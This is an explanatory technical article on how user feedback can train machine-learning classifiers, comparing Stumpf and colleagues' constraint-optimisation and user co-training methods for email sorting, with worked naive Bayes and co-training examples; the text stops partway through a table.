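# Constraint optimisation and user co-training: two ways to turn human feedback into model training

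## How a user's correction can change a trained model

Constraint optimisation and user co-training both train a machine-learning model on the reasons people give when they correct it. Simone Stumpf and colleagues at Oregon State University tried both in 2009 on software that sorts email into folders. Suppose such a program files a message under "Enron News", and the user moves it to "Personal" and explains that it is from Mom. Most learning systems of the time could use the move but not the explanation.

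Moving the message to "Personal" is label feedback. It gives the program one more example of personal mail, including the sender and all the words, but doesn't mark the sender as the reason. If Mom happened to write about a meeting, the program has as much reason to treat "meeting" as a sign of personal mail as it has to treat Mom as one. *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems* (Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues, 2009), the source of this example, uses the term "rich feedback" for corrections that go beyond the label, such as a comment on which words matter. It distinguishes rich feedback from the expert knowledge that designers had long built into models before release. Rich feedback comes after release, from an end user who knows nothing about the algorithm and expects a quick response.

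### What a model learns from a label

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, here folders. It works from features, which for email are mostly the presence or absence of particular words, and from parameters, the numbers that set how much each feature counts. Training chooses the parameters. Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates*, write the task in its standard form:

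trained θ = the θ in Θ that makes Σ L(x, y; θ) smallest, summing over all pairs (x, y) in D

D is the labelled data, which consists of pairs of a message x and its correct folder y. θ is the model's parameters, and Θ is the set of values they may take. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer for x gets further from y. Training is an optimisation problem, so a user's remark can change the model only by changing some part of that problem or by overwriting θ afterwards. The formula leaves out unlabelled data, the messages that the user has never filed, because they have an x but no y. An inbox may hold far more of these messages, though, and their words may form groupings that help with sorting.

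Stumpf and colleagues built both methods on naive Bayes, an old and simple classifier. For every word and folder it estimates the probability that a message in that folder contains the word, and it assumes that words occur independently of one another within a folder. The assumption is false of ordinary prose, but it lets the probabilities multiply, so that their logarithms add. With two folders the whole method comes down to a sum of word weights and a threshold, as NYU's *Linear Separators* shows:

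weight of a word for Personal = log P(word | Personal) − log P(word | not Personal)

threshold = log P(not Personal) − log P(Personal)

The message goes to "Personal" if the weights of its words add up to more than the threshold. In the following example, which uses invented figures, the vocabulary has only two words, "mom" and "meeting", and each of the two folders holds 20 messages. Mom's message contains both words. Logarithms are natural, and each probability is the share of messages in the folder that contain the word.

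| | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| "mom" in Personal / Enron News | 4 of 20 / 1 of 20 | 5 of 21 / 1 of 20 |
| Weight of "mom" | +1.39 | +1.56 |
| "meeting" in Personal / Enron News | 2 of 20 / 10 of 20 | 3 of 21 / 10 of 20 |
| Weight of "meeting" | −1.61 | −1.25 |
| Sum of weights | −0.22 | +0.31 |
| Threshold | 0 | −0.05 |
| Folder | Enron News | Personal |

After the correction, the model classifies the message correctly. But the weight of "meeting", which is irrelevant, rose by 0.36, about twice the 0.17 rise for "mom", the word the user named. "Meeting" was rarer in "Personal", so one more occurrence made a bigger proportional difference. More mail from Mom would gradually correct this, if the user has it and is willing to file it.

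Users often don't have time to label enough examples to train a model. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants her colleague Bob's messages about hockey in a sports folder and his messages about work in a project folder. The hockey season may be over by the time she has labelled enough of them. Kulesza and colleagues also compared feedback on words with labelling. They gave 77 people, none with more than an introductory programming course, 30 minutes to improve a naive Bayes classifier that distinguished newsgroup messages about hockey from messages about baseball. It started with 10 labelled messages and 1,185 unlabelled ones. In one group, 37 people could only label messages. The other 40 people saw explanations of the predictions and could also add words, remove them,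 or change their importance.

The label-only group labelled an average of 182 messages each, against 47 in the other group, but ended with weaker classifiers. Their average F1 was 0.77, against 0.85 for the other group. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a classifier's positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Both groups' classifiers used a short list of words. When Kulesza and colleagues repeated the analysis with every word in the labelled messages as a feature, the label-only group scored higher, at 0.94 against 0.87. Comments on words therefore helped more per action, but labels alone produced better classifiers when there were about four times as many of them and the model could use every word. The 40 people in the other group had also seen explanations that the 37 in the label-only group had not, so the experiment cannot separate the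 benefit of saying more from the benefit of understanding the model better.

### What users offered when they could say anything

When Stumpf and colleagues began, it was unclear whether ordinary users would give reasons, or whether an algorithm could use the reasons they gave. So they ran a think-aloud study, in which people say what they are thinking as they work. *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning* (Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues, 2007) first reported the study, and the 2009 paper repeats it in full as the groundwork for the two methods.

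The study had 13 participants, all students without a computer-science background. It used 122 messages from the mailbox of one employee of Enron, the failed energy company whose email archive is public. The employee had filed them in four folders: Personal, Resumé, Bankrupt and Enron News. The researchers used printouts, pens and a large table because people criticise a rough prototype more freely than something that looks finished. Each participant read 40 sorted messages to become familiar with the folders, then spent three blocks of 15 minutes checking the program's predictions and suggesting improvements.

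Each block used a different kind of explanation. Rule-based explanations came from Ripper, an algorithm that learns if-then rules, such as one that sends anything from a certain colleague to Resumé. Keyword-based explanations came from naive Bayes and listed up to five words in the message with the largest positive weights and up to five with the most negative weights. For one message in Personal, the positive list was "ill", "love", "better", "things" and "god", where "ill" was apparently left over from "I'll". Similarity-based explanations, also from naive Bayes, showed the training message whose deletion would have lowered the score most. Nine of the 13 participants ranked the rules as the easiest to understand. Only four could work out where the program would put a new message under the similarity-based scheme, and none commented favourably on the list of negative keywords.

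People had plenty to say all the same. Stumpf and colleagues counted 331 suggestions and sorted them by the change each would require.

| Type of suggestion | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use different words as features | 175 | 53% | Look for "changes" and "policy" in Enron News |
| Change a word's weight | 39 | 12% | Rank "payroll" above "year" |
| Read the text differently | 34 | 10% | Recognise a web address |
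| Combine features | 17 | 5% | Take a first and a last name together |
| Use relations between messages or people | 14 | 4% | File a reply with the message it answers |
| Other, mostly changes to the algorithm | 52 | 16% | Allow "not" in the rule language |

Some of these corrections are easier to build than others. A program can drop a word by deleting it from the training data. Stumpf and colleagues had already proposed in 2007 that a comment on a word's weight could become a constraint of the form "there should be a positive weight on feature X". Filing a reply with its parent message is much harder, since standard email classifiers process one message at a time.

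The researchers also classified the suggestions by the knowledge behind them. Knowledge of English accounted for 30%, common sense for 36% and knowledge specific to Enron for 15%; most of the rest were too vague to classify. They combined this with the classification by type to estimate how many suggestions Ripper and naive Bayes could absorb without major redesign. Suggestions about words, weights and combinations that needed only English made up 27%. The same types based on common sense added 24%, though the researchers warned that a usable source of common-sense knowledge would be difficult to obtain. The total, a little over half, was a judgement about feasibility, published in 2007 before anyone had tested whether such changes make the sorting more accurate. For the 2009 experiments, they instead kept the suggestions about words and weights, 65% of the total, and assumed that the missing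 knowledge would be available or that the user would supply it.

The small sample is not the only reason to treat these percentages with caution. What people suggested depended on the explanation they had just seen. Keyword explanations, which showed words and their ranking, prompted 69% of the suggestions about weights, and similarity explanations prompted 63% of those about combinations. The participants were also sorting a stranger's email. In 22% of cases, both they and the program disagreed with the folder the owner had chosen. Stumpf and colleagues suspect that the owner knew things nobody else could know, or had misfiled some messages. People sorting their own email would probably have offered more private knowledge, such as "Because it's from Mom."

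### Three ways of updating a model

*Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) reviews 15 studies in which people corrected language-processing models after seeing explanations of them. It distinguishes three ways of using the feedback to change the model.

One way is to change the parameters directly. Participants in the hockey experiment did this when they dragged a bar up or down to change a word's importance. Naive Bayes normally adds an imaginary count, usually one, to each word so that a word never seen in a class does not get zero probability. Dragging the bar up increased the word's imaginary count for one topic. This needs no retraining, and the user sees the effect at once. But a change that corrects the classification of one message can make others wrong, and the size of the change can be arbitrary. One of the reviewed studies raised or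 lowered word weights by 20% in response to feedback, with good results, but Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni remark that it is unclear why, or whether 20% is the best figure.

Another way is to change the training data and train the model again. A developer can correct wrong labels, remove irrelevant words from the texts, write extra examples, or add rough labels to unlabelled ones. Since only the data change, this works with any model, however complex.

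The remaining way is to influence the training process so that the resulting model behaves as the feedback suggests. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni put both 2009 methods in this category. Constraint optimisation translates the feedback into conditions on the training problem. User co-training turns the feedback into a second, very simple classifier, which labels some of the unlabelled messages for the main model, which will do the sorting.

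Where user co-training belongs is debatable. The main model ultimately receives a batch of newly labelled messages, and Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni themselves count rough labels on unlabelled examples as a change to the data. Chen and colleagues instead divide the field by which part of the training formula the feedback changes, which can be the data D, the loss L or the permitted set Θ. Under their scheme, a constraint belongs with the loss, or with Θ if no solution may break it, while user co-training changes only D.

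The content of a user's remark does not determine which technique the developer must use. For example, a public official wants a model that rates funding proposals to give a project a higher rating the more people it serves. The developer can meet this request by adding or removing data points until the pattern appears, adding a penalty to the loss for violating it, or searching only among parameter values that satisfy it. Each technique has different drawbacks.

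### What "model-agnostic" covers

A model-agnostic method works with many kinds of learning algorithm and does not rely on the internal structure of any of them. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni give user co-training as their example of such a method within the third route. They contrast it with feedback that supervises a model's attention weights, which cannot be used on a model without an attention mechanism.

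Stumpf and colleagues say that user co-training, too, can use any learning algorithm as its main model. The algorithm only has to report how confident it is in each folder and accept new training examples, and the user needs a fairly large stock of unsorted mail. An algorithm that meets these conditions won't necessarily give good results, though. When the researchers replaced naive Bayes with Ripper, they saw no substantial improvement.

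Constraints are general in a weaker sense. Stumpf and colleagues point out that most learning algorithms solve an optimisation problem during training or prediction. A developer can in principle add conditions to that problem, but the conditions have to refer to something inside the model. The 2009 constraints refer to the probabilities of naive Bayes, so "this word is a sign of Personal" becomes a requirement that the word's log ratio, the weight in the example above, be greater than zero. Ripper uses rules and has no such ratio to constrain. Logistic regression also adds up word weights and could take a similar condition on the sign of a weight. But it fits all its weights together instead of reading each one off from word frequencies, so someone would have to restate the condition and solve a different problem. Stumpf and colleagues applied their constraints only to naive Bayes and left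 logistic regression, Ripper and support vector machines to future work.

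## Feedback as constraints on the optimiser

Constrained training keeps the loss that a model already minimises but limits the parameter values it may settle on. With L(θ) for the total loss on the labelled data, the problem becomes:

make L(θ) as small as possible, subject to g(θ) ≤ 0

The function g turns a requirement into a number that is positive when the parameters break the requirement and zero or negative when they meet it. A problem can have many such constraints. The parameter values that meet all of them form the feasible set, and the solution is the value in that set with the lowest loss.

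One word is enough to show the effect. Suppose a user has filed ten messages under "Personal" and ten under "Enron News", and the word "weekend" occurs in two of the Personal messages and three of the others. Let p be the probability that a Personal message contains the word, and q the same probability for Enron News. Naive Bayes chooses the values that make the observed messages most probable, which amounts to minimising this loss:

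L(p, q) = −[2 log p + 8 log(1 − p) + 3 log q + 7 log(1 − q)]

Without constraints, the solution is the observed shares, p = 0.2 and q = 0.3. The word's weight for Personal is log(0.2/0.3), or −0.41, so the program treats "weekend" as evidence for Enron News. The user then says that the word is a sign of Personal. This becomes the constraint that the weight must be at least zero, so g is log q − log p.

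The unconstrained answer breaks the constraint, so the best feasible answer lies on the edge of the feasible set, where p and q are equal. Their best shared value is the word's overall frequency, 5 in 20, or 0.25. This makes the word's weight zero, so the retrained model ignores the word even though the user said that it pointed to Personal.

Oregon State researchers had met this effect before the email experiments. In *Learning from Sparse Data by Exploiting Monotonicity Constraints*, Altendorf, Restificar and Dietterich (2005) trained Bayesian networks, a family of probability models that includes naive Bayes. They added expert statements of the form "the higher X is, the more likely a high Y", such as that diabetes is more likely at a higher body mass index. When the data contradicted this statement, the best-fitting model under that constraint gave everyone the same risk regardless of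 body mass. Altendorf and colleagues thought it debatable whether an expert would want this. They considered the proper solution to be a prior belief that data could gradually overturn, but used a margin instead because it took less computation.

A margin is the amount by which an inequality must hold. With a margin δ, the constraint on "weekend" becomes log p − log q ≥ δ. At δ = 0.4, p must be at least 1.49 times q, and the best values are about p = 0.29 and q = 0.20. The weight is then +0.40, so the word now counts towards Personal.

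### What a constraint costs

A standard way to solve a constrained problem is to add the constraint to the loss at an adjustable price. The sum is the Lagrangian:

L(θ) + λ g(θ), with λ ≥ 0

The weight λ is the Lagrange multiplier. Training minimises the Lagrangian over the model's parameters while maximising it over λ. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), a paper on constraints in deep learning, describes a simple procedure that alternates between the two. The multiplier rises while the parameters violate the constraint, which pushes the next parameter update towards satisfying it. When the constraint is satisfied with a margin, the multiplier falls, but never below zero.

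For "weekend", setting the derivatives of the Lagrangian to zero gives an exact answer:

p = (2 + λ) / (10 + λ)

q = (3 − λ) / (10 − λ)

The constraint therefore has the same effect as λ extra Personal messages containing the word and λ fewer Enron News messages containing it.

| Messages with the word (Personal / Enron News) | Constraint | p | q | Weight | Loss | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
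| 2 / 3 | None | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.41 | 11.11 | – |
| 2 / 3 | δ = 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 11.25 | 0.67 |
| 2 / 3 | δ = 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.20 | +0.40 | 11.64 | 1.30 |
| 3 / 2 | δ = 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | +0.41 | 11.11 | 0 |

At δ = 0, the user's remark counts for two-thirds of a message in each folder. If the mailbox were ten times as large, with the word in 20 of 100 Personal messages and 30 of 100 others, the probabilities would still be 0.25 each, but λ would be 6.7. The multiplier grows as much as needed to outweigh the evidence against the remark, however much there is.

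The multiplier also measures how sensitive the solution is to the constraint. Raising δ from zero to a small value increases the loss by about 0.67δ. Two recent papers, *Everywhere Learning* (2026) and *Learning Samples Importance* (2026), put a constraint on each data point and use the multipliers to find the points where tightening the constraint would increase the loss most.

A zero multiplier means that the feedback did not change the model, as in the last row of the table. There, "weekend" occurs in three Personal messages and two others, and the unconstrained answer, 0.30 and 0.20, already satisfies the user's condition. Even a margin of 0.4 would make no difference, because the weight is already 0.41. If three more Enron News messages containing the word arrived, its share there would rise to 5 of 13, and the constraint would then keep p above its unconstrained value.

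### Hard constraints, soft constraints and penalties

A hard constraint is one that no accepted solution may break. A soft constraint allows violations at a price. The usual way to write one is with a slack variable, here s, which measures how far the solution falls short:

make L(p, q) + C·s as small as possible, subject to log p − log q ≥ δ − s and s ≥ 0

C is the penalty per unit of shortfall, and the multiplier can't rise above it. In the first "weekend" example with δ = 0, full compliance needs a multiplier of 0.67, so any C above that gives the same result as a hard constraint. With C = 0.3, training stops before full compliance, at p = 0.22 and q = 0.28. The word still counts for Enron News, but only about half as much as before. With ten times the mail and the same C, the probabilities would be 0.202 and 0.298, almost exactly those in the messages. A soft constraint has less effect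 as contrary evidence accumulates, which suits a remark that may be wrong.

*Knowledge-Based Support Vector Machine Classifiers* (Fung, Mangasarian and Shavlik, 2002) had already used constraints with slack to add expert knowledge to a classifier. A linear support vector machine separates two classes with a plane, chosen partly to leave a wide gap between them. The paper adds rules about whole regions, such as a doctors' rule that breast cancer is likely to recur if at least five lymph nodes are affected and the tumour measures at least 4 cm. The constraint requires the entire region to lie on the "recurs" side of the plane. A region contains infinitely many points, but if its sides are flat, a theorem from linear programming reduces the requirement to a finite list of conditions. Each condition has a slack variable, and a weight in the objective sets the penalty for using it.

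The method becomes an ordinary support vector machine when the rules have no weight, and it learns from the rules alone when the training examples have none. Two of the doctors' rules, applied directly, covered only 32 of 110 patients and classified 22 of those correctly. Used as constraints, with no patient data, the same rules produced a classifier that was 66.4% accurate, compared with 66.2% for a support vector machine trained on all the data. Fung and colleagues also confirmed in numerical tests that deleting the parts of a rule with zero multipliers left the solution unchanged.

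Fixed penalties are easy to confuse with soft constraints. A fixed penalty replaces the constraint with a term c·g(θ) in the loss, where the coefficient c is chosen in advance. Unlike a soft constraint's penalty on slack, this term keeps pushing the model after it has met the requirement. If "weekend" occurs in three Personal messages and two others, a constraint with δ = 0 has no effect, but a fixed penalty of 0.67 moves the probabilities from 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.34 and 0.14.

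Ramirez and colleagues object that a coefficient sets a trade-off between fit and compliance, when the developer wants to set the level of compliance. To get equal probabilities in the first example, the developer would have to know that the coefficient is 0.67, and would need a new one as soon as more mail arrived. In one of their experiments, which aimed to remove half of a neural network's parameters, finding a suitable penalty coefficient took seven training runs.

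In other problems no coefficient works. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos x for x between 0 and 90 degrees while keeping sin x below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is 30 degrees. A fixed penalty with a coefficient below 1 produces 90 degrees, which breaks the limit, and one above 1 produces 0 degrees, which gives up far more of the objective than necessary. The researchers object to penalties only for non-negotiable requirements, and accept that penalties may suit preferences. A user's opinion about one word seems closer to a preference, so the case for hard constraints is weaker here than for a legal limit.

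### The 2009 algorithm

Stumpf and colleagues used three types of constraint. Their full procedure is as follows:

1. Combine the original training messages with the messages the user has reviewed, using the folders the user chose.
2. Delete every word that the user removed from an explanation or made less important (type 1).
3. For every word that the user added or made more important, require log [P(word | chosen folder) / P(word | other folders)] > δ (type 2).
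4. For the same word, take the ten words that best predict the chosen folder among those the user did not select. For each of these rivals, require P(chosen folder | user's word) > P(chosen folder | rival) + θ (type 3).
5. Find the probabilities that maximise the likelihood of all the messages under these conditions.

In step 4, θ is a margin between 0 and 1 that the developer sets, not the θ that stands for a model's parameters. The probabilities in that step are also conditioned in the opposite direction from those in step 3. Type 2 concerns how often the word appears in a folder's messages, and type 3 concerns how likely the folder is when the word appears, which Stumpf and colleagues call the word's predictiveness.

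Ordinary naive Bayes needs only counts, but step 5 needs a search, for which the researchers used the non-linear solver in Lindo, an optimisation package. Type 1 needs no solver, because the word is removed from the classifier. Type 2 is the constraint in the "weekend" example. If δ = 0 and the data contradict the user, types 1 and 2 have the same effect on sorting, because the word gets a weight of zero whether the user called it important or wanted the program to ignore it.

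A less obvious side effect of Type 3 is that marking a word as important for a folder can make some messages containing it less likely to go there. Suppose "mom" occurs in four of ten Personal messages and two of ten others, while "love" occurs in five Personal messages and one other. With folders of equal size, the predictiveness of "mom" for Personal is 4/6, or 0.67, and that of "love" is 5/6, or 0.83. The user makes "mom" more important and doesn't mention "love". With θ = 0, "mom" must be at least as predictive as "love", and the best-fitting solution makes both about 0.75. The solver raises the weight of "mom" from 0.69 to 1.10 and cuts that of "love" from 1.61 to 1.10. The sum of the two weights falls from 2.30 to 2.20, so a message containing both words is slightly less likely to go to Personal than before the feedback.

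Larger margins make this worse. No probability can exceed 1, so θ = 0.8 forces each of the ten rival words down to a predictiveness of at most 0.2. If the two folders are the same size, a word with a predictiveness of 0.2 is four times as common in the other folder as in Personal. Ten words that were the best signs of Personal in the data would become strong evidence against it.

Stumpf and colleagues call type 1 hard and types 2 and 3 soft. They say that δ and θ control hardness, with lower values giving softer constraints. But the algorithm allows no violations of any type. A solution that misses a type 2 constraint is unacceptable whether δ is 0 or 0.8, so all three types are hard in the usual sense. δ and θ are margins that determine how much a constraint requires. Even with both at zero, the setting the paper treats as softest, the user's feedback would override any number of messages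 that contradicted it. In an earlier paper, *Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces* (2008), Stumpf, Sullivan and many of the same colleagues come closer to the usual terminology, discussing the method alongside other work that treats feedback as hard constraints.

### The case for constraints

Stumpf and colleagues expected constraints to appeal to users because feedback would take effect immediately, the program could explain its behaviour in the user's own terms, and each constraint could vary in strength.

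The claim about speed is correct, within limits. In the "weekend" example, a single remark with a margin of 0.4 moves the word's weight from −0.41 to +0.40. To get the same result from labels alone, the user would have to file five more Personal messages containing the word. But the remark has this effect only if the weight learned from the data conflicts with it and the margin is large enough. Otherwise the weight ends up at zero or stays where it was. And a change in one word's weight may not move any message to another folder. Stumpf and colleagues found that the words participants chose were sometimes such a small fraction of the vocabulary that the classifier's decisions hardly changed.

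For feedback to take effect immediately, the solver must also be fast and reliable enough to run while the user waits. The 2009 experiments did not test this, because they ran offline on feedback that the researchers had already collected. For a similar problem, Altendorf and colleagues used a search that started from the unconstrained fit. If that fit violated the constraints, the search increased the penalty on violations until it reached a feasible solution. It sometimes failed to converge, and they had to change the penalty slightly and restart it, possibly many times.

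Explanation works best for type 2, because "This word should count towards Personal" is close to what the user said and a program can repeat it back. It is harder to explain why a word the user called important now has no weight. The other types match the feedback less closely. When a participant wanted a word to count a little less, the word was deleted. When a participant wanted a word to count more, their feedback also produced ten comparisons with other words that they hadn't asked for.

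Nobody showed these constraints to users, but the 2008 study gives some idea of how people react when a program appears to ignore their feedback. In it, 43 students corrected an email sorter by adding, removing and reweighting words. The sorter used user co-training instead of constraints, so the study doesn't test this method directly. Sixteen students complained that the system learned too little from them. One, who understood that heavier words should pull messages into a folder, wrote that "what I did frequently seemed to have little effect." Stumpf and colleagues concluded that users expect the system to follow their suggestions and want to see that it has. A constraint with a zero multiplier would disappoint them on both counts, unless the interface explained that the model already satisfied it.

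The strength of the constraints can be adjusted only through the margin, δ. Unlike a penalty coefficient, the margin has a clear meaning, since δ = 0.4 makes the user's word about one and a half times as common in the chosen folder as elsewhere. However, the margin cannot represent a user's doubt. A user who thinks that a word is probably a sign of Personal needs a constraint that gives way to contrary evidence, and lowering δ does not provide one. The developer would have to add a penalty for violations.

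The adjustment also had surprisingly little effect in the experiment. Stumpf and colleagues tried margins up to 0.8 and avoided higher values for fear of overfitting, which means fitting the available examples so closely that the model does worse on new ones. Changing θ from 0 to 0.4 with δ fixed left accuracy the same, to two decimal places, for all 13 participants' keyword feedback. This is odd, because the constraint should drastically weaken a folder's best words. Perhaps the affected words did not determine where any message was filed, or perhaps the solver did not enforce type 3 as the paper states it. The published results are not enough to tell. Stumpf and colleagues found the hardness of the constraints "very difficult to set".

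### What the method assumes and how it fails

A constraint turns a remark about one message into a rule for the whole folder, so the remark needs to be true in general. "Because it's from Mom" probably is, since her next message will also be personal. A participant may be right to point to "weekend" in a message about a family visit, but elsewhere in the folder the word might just as easily refer to a server shutdown.

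Experts make the same mistake. Altendorf and colleagues built a model of survival after breast cancer surgery, deliberately without looking at the data first, and assumed that survival becomes less likely with age. In the data, both young and old patients had a high chance of survival, and none of the three factors in the model was individually related to the outcome. Naive Bayes and a rule that always guessed the most common outcome both did better than the constrained model at every training size, up to 50 examples. The researchers blamed both the constraints and their assumptions about the model's structure, so it is unclear how much of the poor performance came from the constraints alone.

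Their other results are more favourable. Across the five datasets, constraints with no margin did about as well as or better than the same network without constraints at nearly all training sizes. With margins, accuracy improved more slowly as examples were added. A margin is most useful when there is little data, but it doesn't shrink when there is enough data to show that it is too large.

The method also assumes that the model has a parameter for what the user means. In the think-aloud study, the program had a feature for each sender, so a constraint could express "it's from Mom". A request to keep replies with the messages they answer has no corresponding parameter, and changing δ or θ can't add one. If the developer instead uses the closest condition the model can express, such as a higher weight for a word that both messages contain, the solver will enforce it as strictly as it would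 have enforced the real request.

The remaining assumption is that all the constraints can hold at once. If they can't, the problem is infeasible, meaning the feasible set is empty. Suppose the user calls "meeting" a sign of Personal in one message and a sign of Enron News in another. With δ = 0, the closest fit to both remarks makes the word equally common in the two folders. With δ = 0.4, the word would have to be about one and a half times as common in each folder as in the other, which is impossible.

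Constraints that are each reasonable can also conflict because of their margins. Altendorf and colleagues describe an outcome that depends on two factors with three levels each. Going from the lowest combination to the highest takes four steps, and the probability must change by at least the margin at every step. Since it can change by at most 1 in total, any margin above 0.25 leaves no solution. In practice, their search had difficulty finding feasible solutions even with margins that were possible in theory.

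An infeasible problem is at least a sign that something is wrong, and a program could ask the user which remark to keep. It could also relax constraints automatically, but choosing which ones is difficult. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024), which limits a model's error at each future time step, notes that the effect of loosening one constraint is hard to predict because it depends on the model, the data and the learning algorithm. It uses resilient constrained learning, which determines during training how far to relax each constraint. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) presents the same technique with a penalty that grows with the square of the relaxation, and notes that this also keeps the multipliers from growing too large. The 2009 algorithm had no equivalent, although the slack variables of Fung and colleagues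 would have served much the same purpose.

Feedback can also fail by being redundant, which means that the model already satisfies the constraint and its multiplier is zero. Stumpf and colleagues found that participants tended to choose the most prominent words in a folder, such as "enron" for Enron News. The prominence that makes these words easy for people to notice also makes them easy for naive Bayes to learn from a few examples, so the most natural feedback was often the least useful. A program could check for redundancy before training by comparing each remark with the current weights, and ask the user for feedback that the model doesn't already satisfy.

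Over-constraint occurs when a solution exists but the constraints force the model into worse parameter values than the data alone would give. Every constraint that has an effect makes the model fit its labelled messages less well, which is worthwhile only if the user's remark predicts future mail better than the evidence it overrides. The number of constraints also grows quickly, because each word the user makes more important adds one of type 2 and ten of type 3. Five such words produce 55 constraints, 50 of which also involve words the user never selected.

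Stumpf and colleagues investigated why the constrained classifiers were, on average, less accurate than classifiers trained on label corrections alone, and found both redundancy and over-constraint. Raising the margin δ can make a redundant remark affect the model, but it also tightens every constraint that was already distorting it, because one value of δ applied to all the words a participant chose.

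## Co-training and the conditions under which it works

The constraint method learns only from messages that someone has filed, while user co-training also learns from unfiled ones. It adapts co-training, a form of semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. In co-training, two classifiers use different information about the same examples, and each labels examples for the other to train on.

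*Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) introduced the method for sorting web pages. Suppose a program has to find professors' home pages. Every page has two views, or separate sets of features: the words on the page and the words in links to it. A link that reads "my advisor" probably leads to a professor's page. A program given this rule can use such links to label pages, then learn from the text of those pages that "research interests" is also a sign of a professor. It can then recognise professors' pages even when the links to them are uninformative.

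The algorithm works as follows, with the settings that Blum and Mitchell used:

1. Draw a pool of 75 pages at random from the unlabelled pages.
2. Train one naive Bayes classifier on the page text of the labelled examples, and another on their link text.
3. From the pool, take the one page that the page-text classifier is most confident is positive and the three that it is most confident are negative. Do the same with the link-text classifier.
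4. Add these pages to the shared training set, with the labels that the classifiers gave them.
5. Refill the pool with eight random pages and return to step 2, for 30 rounds in all.

The labels added in step 4 are pseudo-labels, which a model assigns and training treats as if a person had given them. The algorithm never revises or removes them. In an earlier version, the classifiers chose from the whole unlabelled set instead of a small pool, and the results were worse. Blum and Mitchell presume that a small pool forces the classifiers to pick more representative pages.

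They tested the method on 1,051 pages from four university computer science departments. Course home pages made up 22% of the pages. In each of five runs, they set aside 263 pages for testing, kept the labels of three course pages and nine others, and treated the remaining 776 pages as unlabelled. Thirty rounds can add 240 pseudo-labels, or 20 for every label from a person. The table gives the average error rates on the test pages.

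| | Page text | Link text | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 labelled pages only | 12.9% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| Co-training | 6.2% | 11.6% | 5.0% |

The combined classifier multiplies the probabilities from the page-text and link-text classifiers. Always answering "not a course page" would give an error rate of 22%. Co-training halved the page-text classifier's error but barely reduced the link-text classifier's, perhaps because links contain few words. Blum and Mitchell called for more experiments because they had tried only one dataset and one target.

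Wang and Zhou (2007), in *Analyzing Co-training Style Algorithms*, later used the same pages with support vector machines and a much smaller set of features. Starting from 12 labels, 60 rounds of co-training reduced the average error over 20 runs from 15.1% to 11.9% in one view and from 17.9% to 12.7% in the other, a smaller improvement than in the earlier experiment.

### What the original proof assumes

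Blum and Mitchell's analysis makes three assumptions. Each view must be sufficient, which means that some function of the page text alone gives the correct label, and so does some function of the link text alone. The two target functions must also agree on every page that can occur. With x₁ for the page text and x₂ for the link text, these two assumptions together say:

f₁(x₁) = f₂(x₂) = the correct label

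Unlabelled pages are informative because the two views of a page must agree on its label. If pages A and B have identical link text, and pages B and C have identical page text, then all three must have the same label, so a person only needs to label one of them. Suppose that each view has N possible values, half of them positive, and that all permitted pairs are equally likely. A program that memorised a single view would need a number of labels proportional to N. Blum and Mitchell show that with both views, roughly N log N unlabelled pages are enough to connect all the values into two groups, each of which then needs only one label. *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), a survey of theory, describes the more general idea that a learner can use unlabelled data to find and discard pairs of classifiers that disagree.

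Blum and Mitchell acknowledge that real pages will sometimes break this assumption. Ling, Du and Zhou measure sufficiency by training classifiers on the whole labelled dataset. They call the views sufficient if accuracy is above a threshold, such as 90%, with each view alone and with both together. This check needs many labelled examples, so someone who has only 12 can't run it.

The remaining assumption is that the views are independent given the label:

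P(x₁ | x₂, label) = P(x₁ | label)

Independence here means that, among course pages, the words in the links don't help predict the words on the page. Blum and Mitchell thought this somewhat plausible, because different people write the page and the links. But they also remark that their theorem can be read as showing why it isn't, since few real problems are as easy as independence would make them. Under independence, a program can learn to classify pages from one view using only a weak hint from the other and enough unlabelled data, provided that the target is learnable from randomly mislabelled examples. The hint only has to apply to a non-negligible share of pages and make the positive class noticeably more likely.

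### Why independence matters: 200 pages, varied or nearly identical

Suppose 500 of 1,000 unlabelled pages are course pages. A rule about link text matches 200 pages, and 190 of these are course pages, so its precision is 95%. The page-text classifier has to learn from the rule's output.

If the views are independent given the label, the rule's choice of course pages does not depend on their text. In terms of their words, the 190 correct pages are then a random sample of the 500 course pages, and the 10 mistakes are a random sample of the other 500. The page-text classifier therefore receives, in effect, a random sample of pages with random labelling errors.

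Blum and Mitchell's proof treats every page on which the rule does not fire as a negative. With p for the share of positives, c for the share of pages on which the rule fires and q for its precision, the two error rates are:

α = 1 − qc/p = 0.62 (course pages labelled negative)

β = (1 − q)c/(1 − p) = 0.02 (other pages labelled positive)

A 62% error rate on course pages is acceptable because the proof requires only that α + β be less than 1, which is true whenever the rule is more precise than a random guess. Here the sum is 0.64. A program could randomly choose 300 of the 800 pages labelled negative and relabel them as positive, which would make both error rates 38.75%. Because this noise is random and below 50%, an algorithm that tolerates random noise can learn from these labels if it has enough of them. In practice the program wouldn't know α and β, so the proof uses a program that tries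 every possible number of relabelled pages and compares the results on separate test data.

Naive Bayes can learn something even without relabelling. Suppose "exam" occurs on 40% of course pages and 10% of other pages, while the irrelevant word "Tuesday" occurs on 40% of both. The table compares two cases. In the first, the 190 correct pages are as varied as course pages in general. In the second, they are near-duplicates from a single template that contains "Tuesday" but not "exam". Both words occur on the same total number of course pages in each case.

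| | Varied pages | Near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| "exam" in the 200 / the other 800 | 77 / 173 | 1 / 249 |
| Weight of "exam" for course pages | +0.58 | −4.13 |
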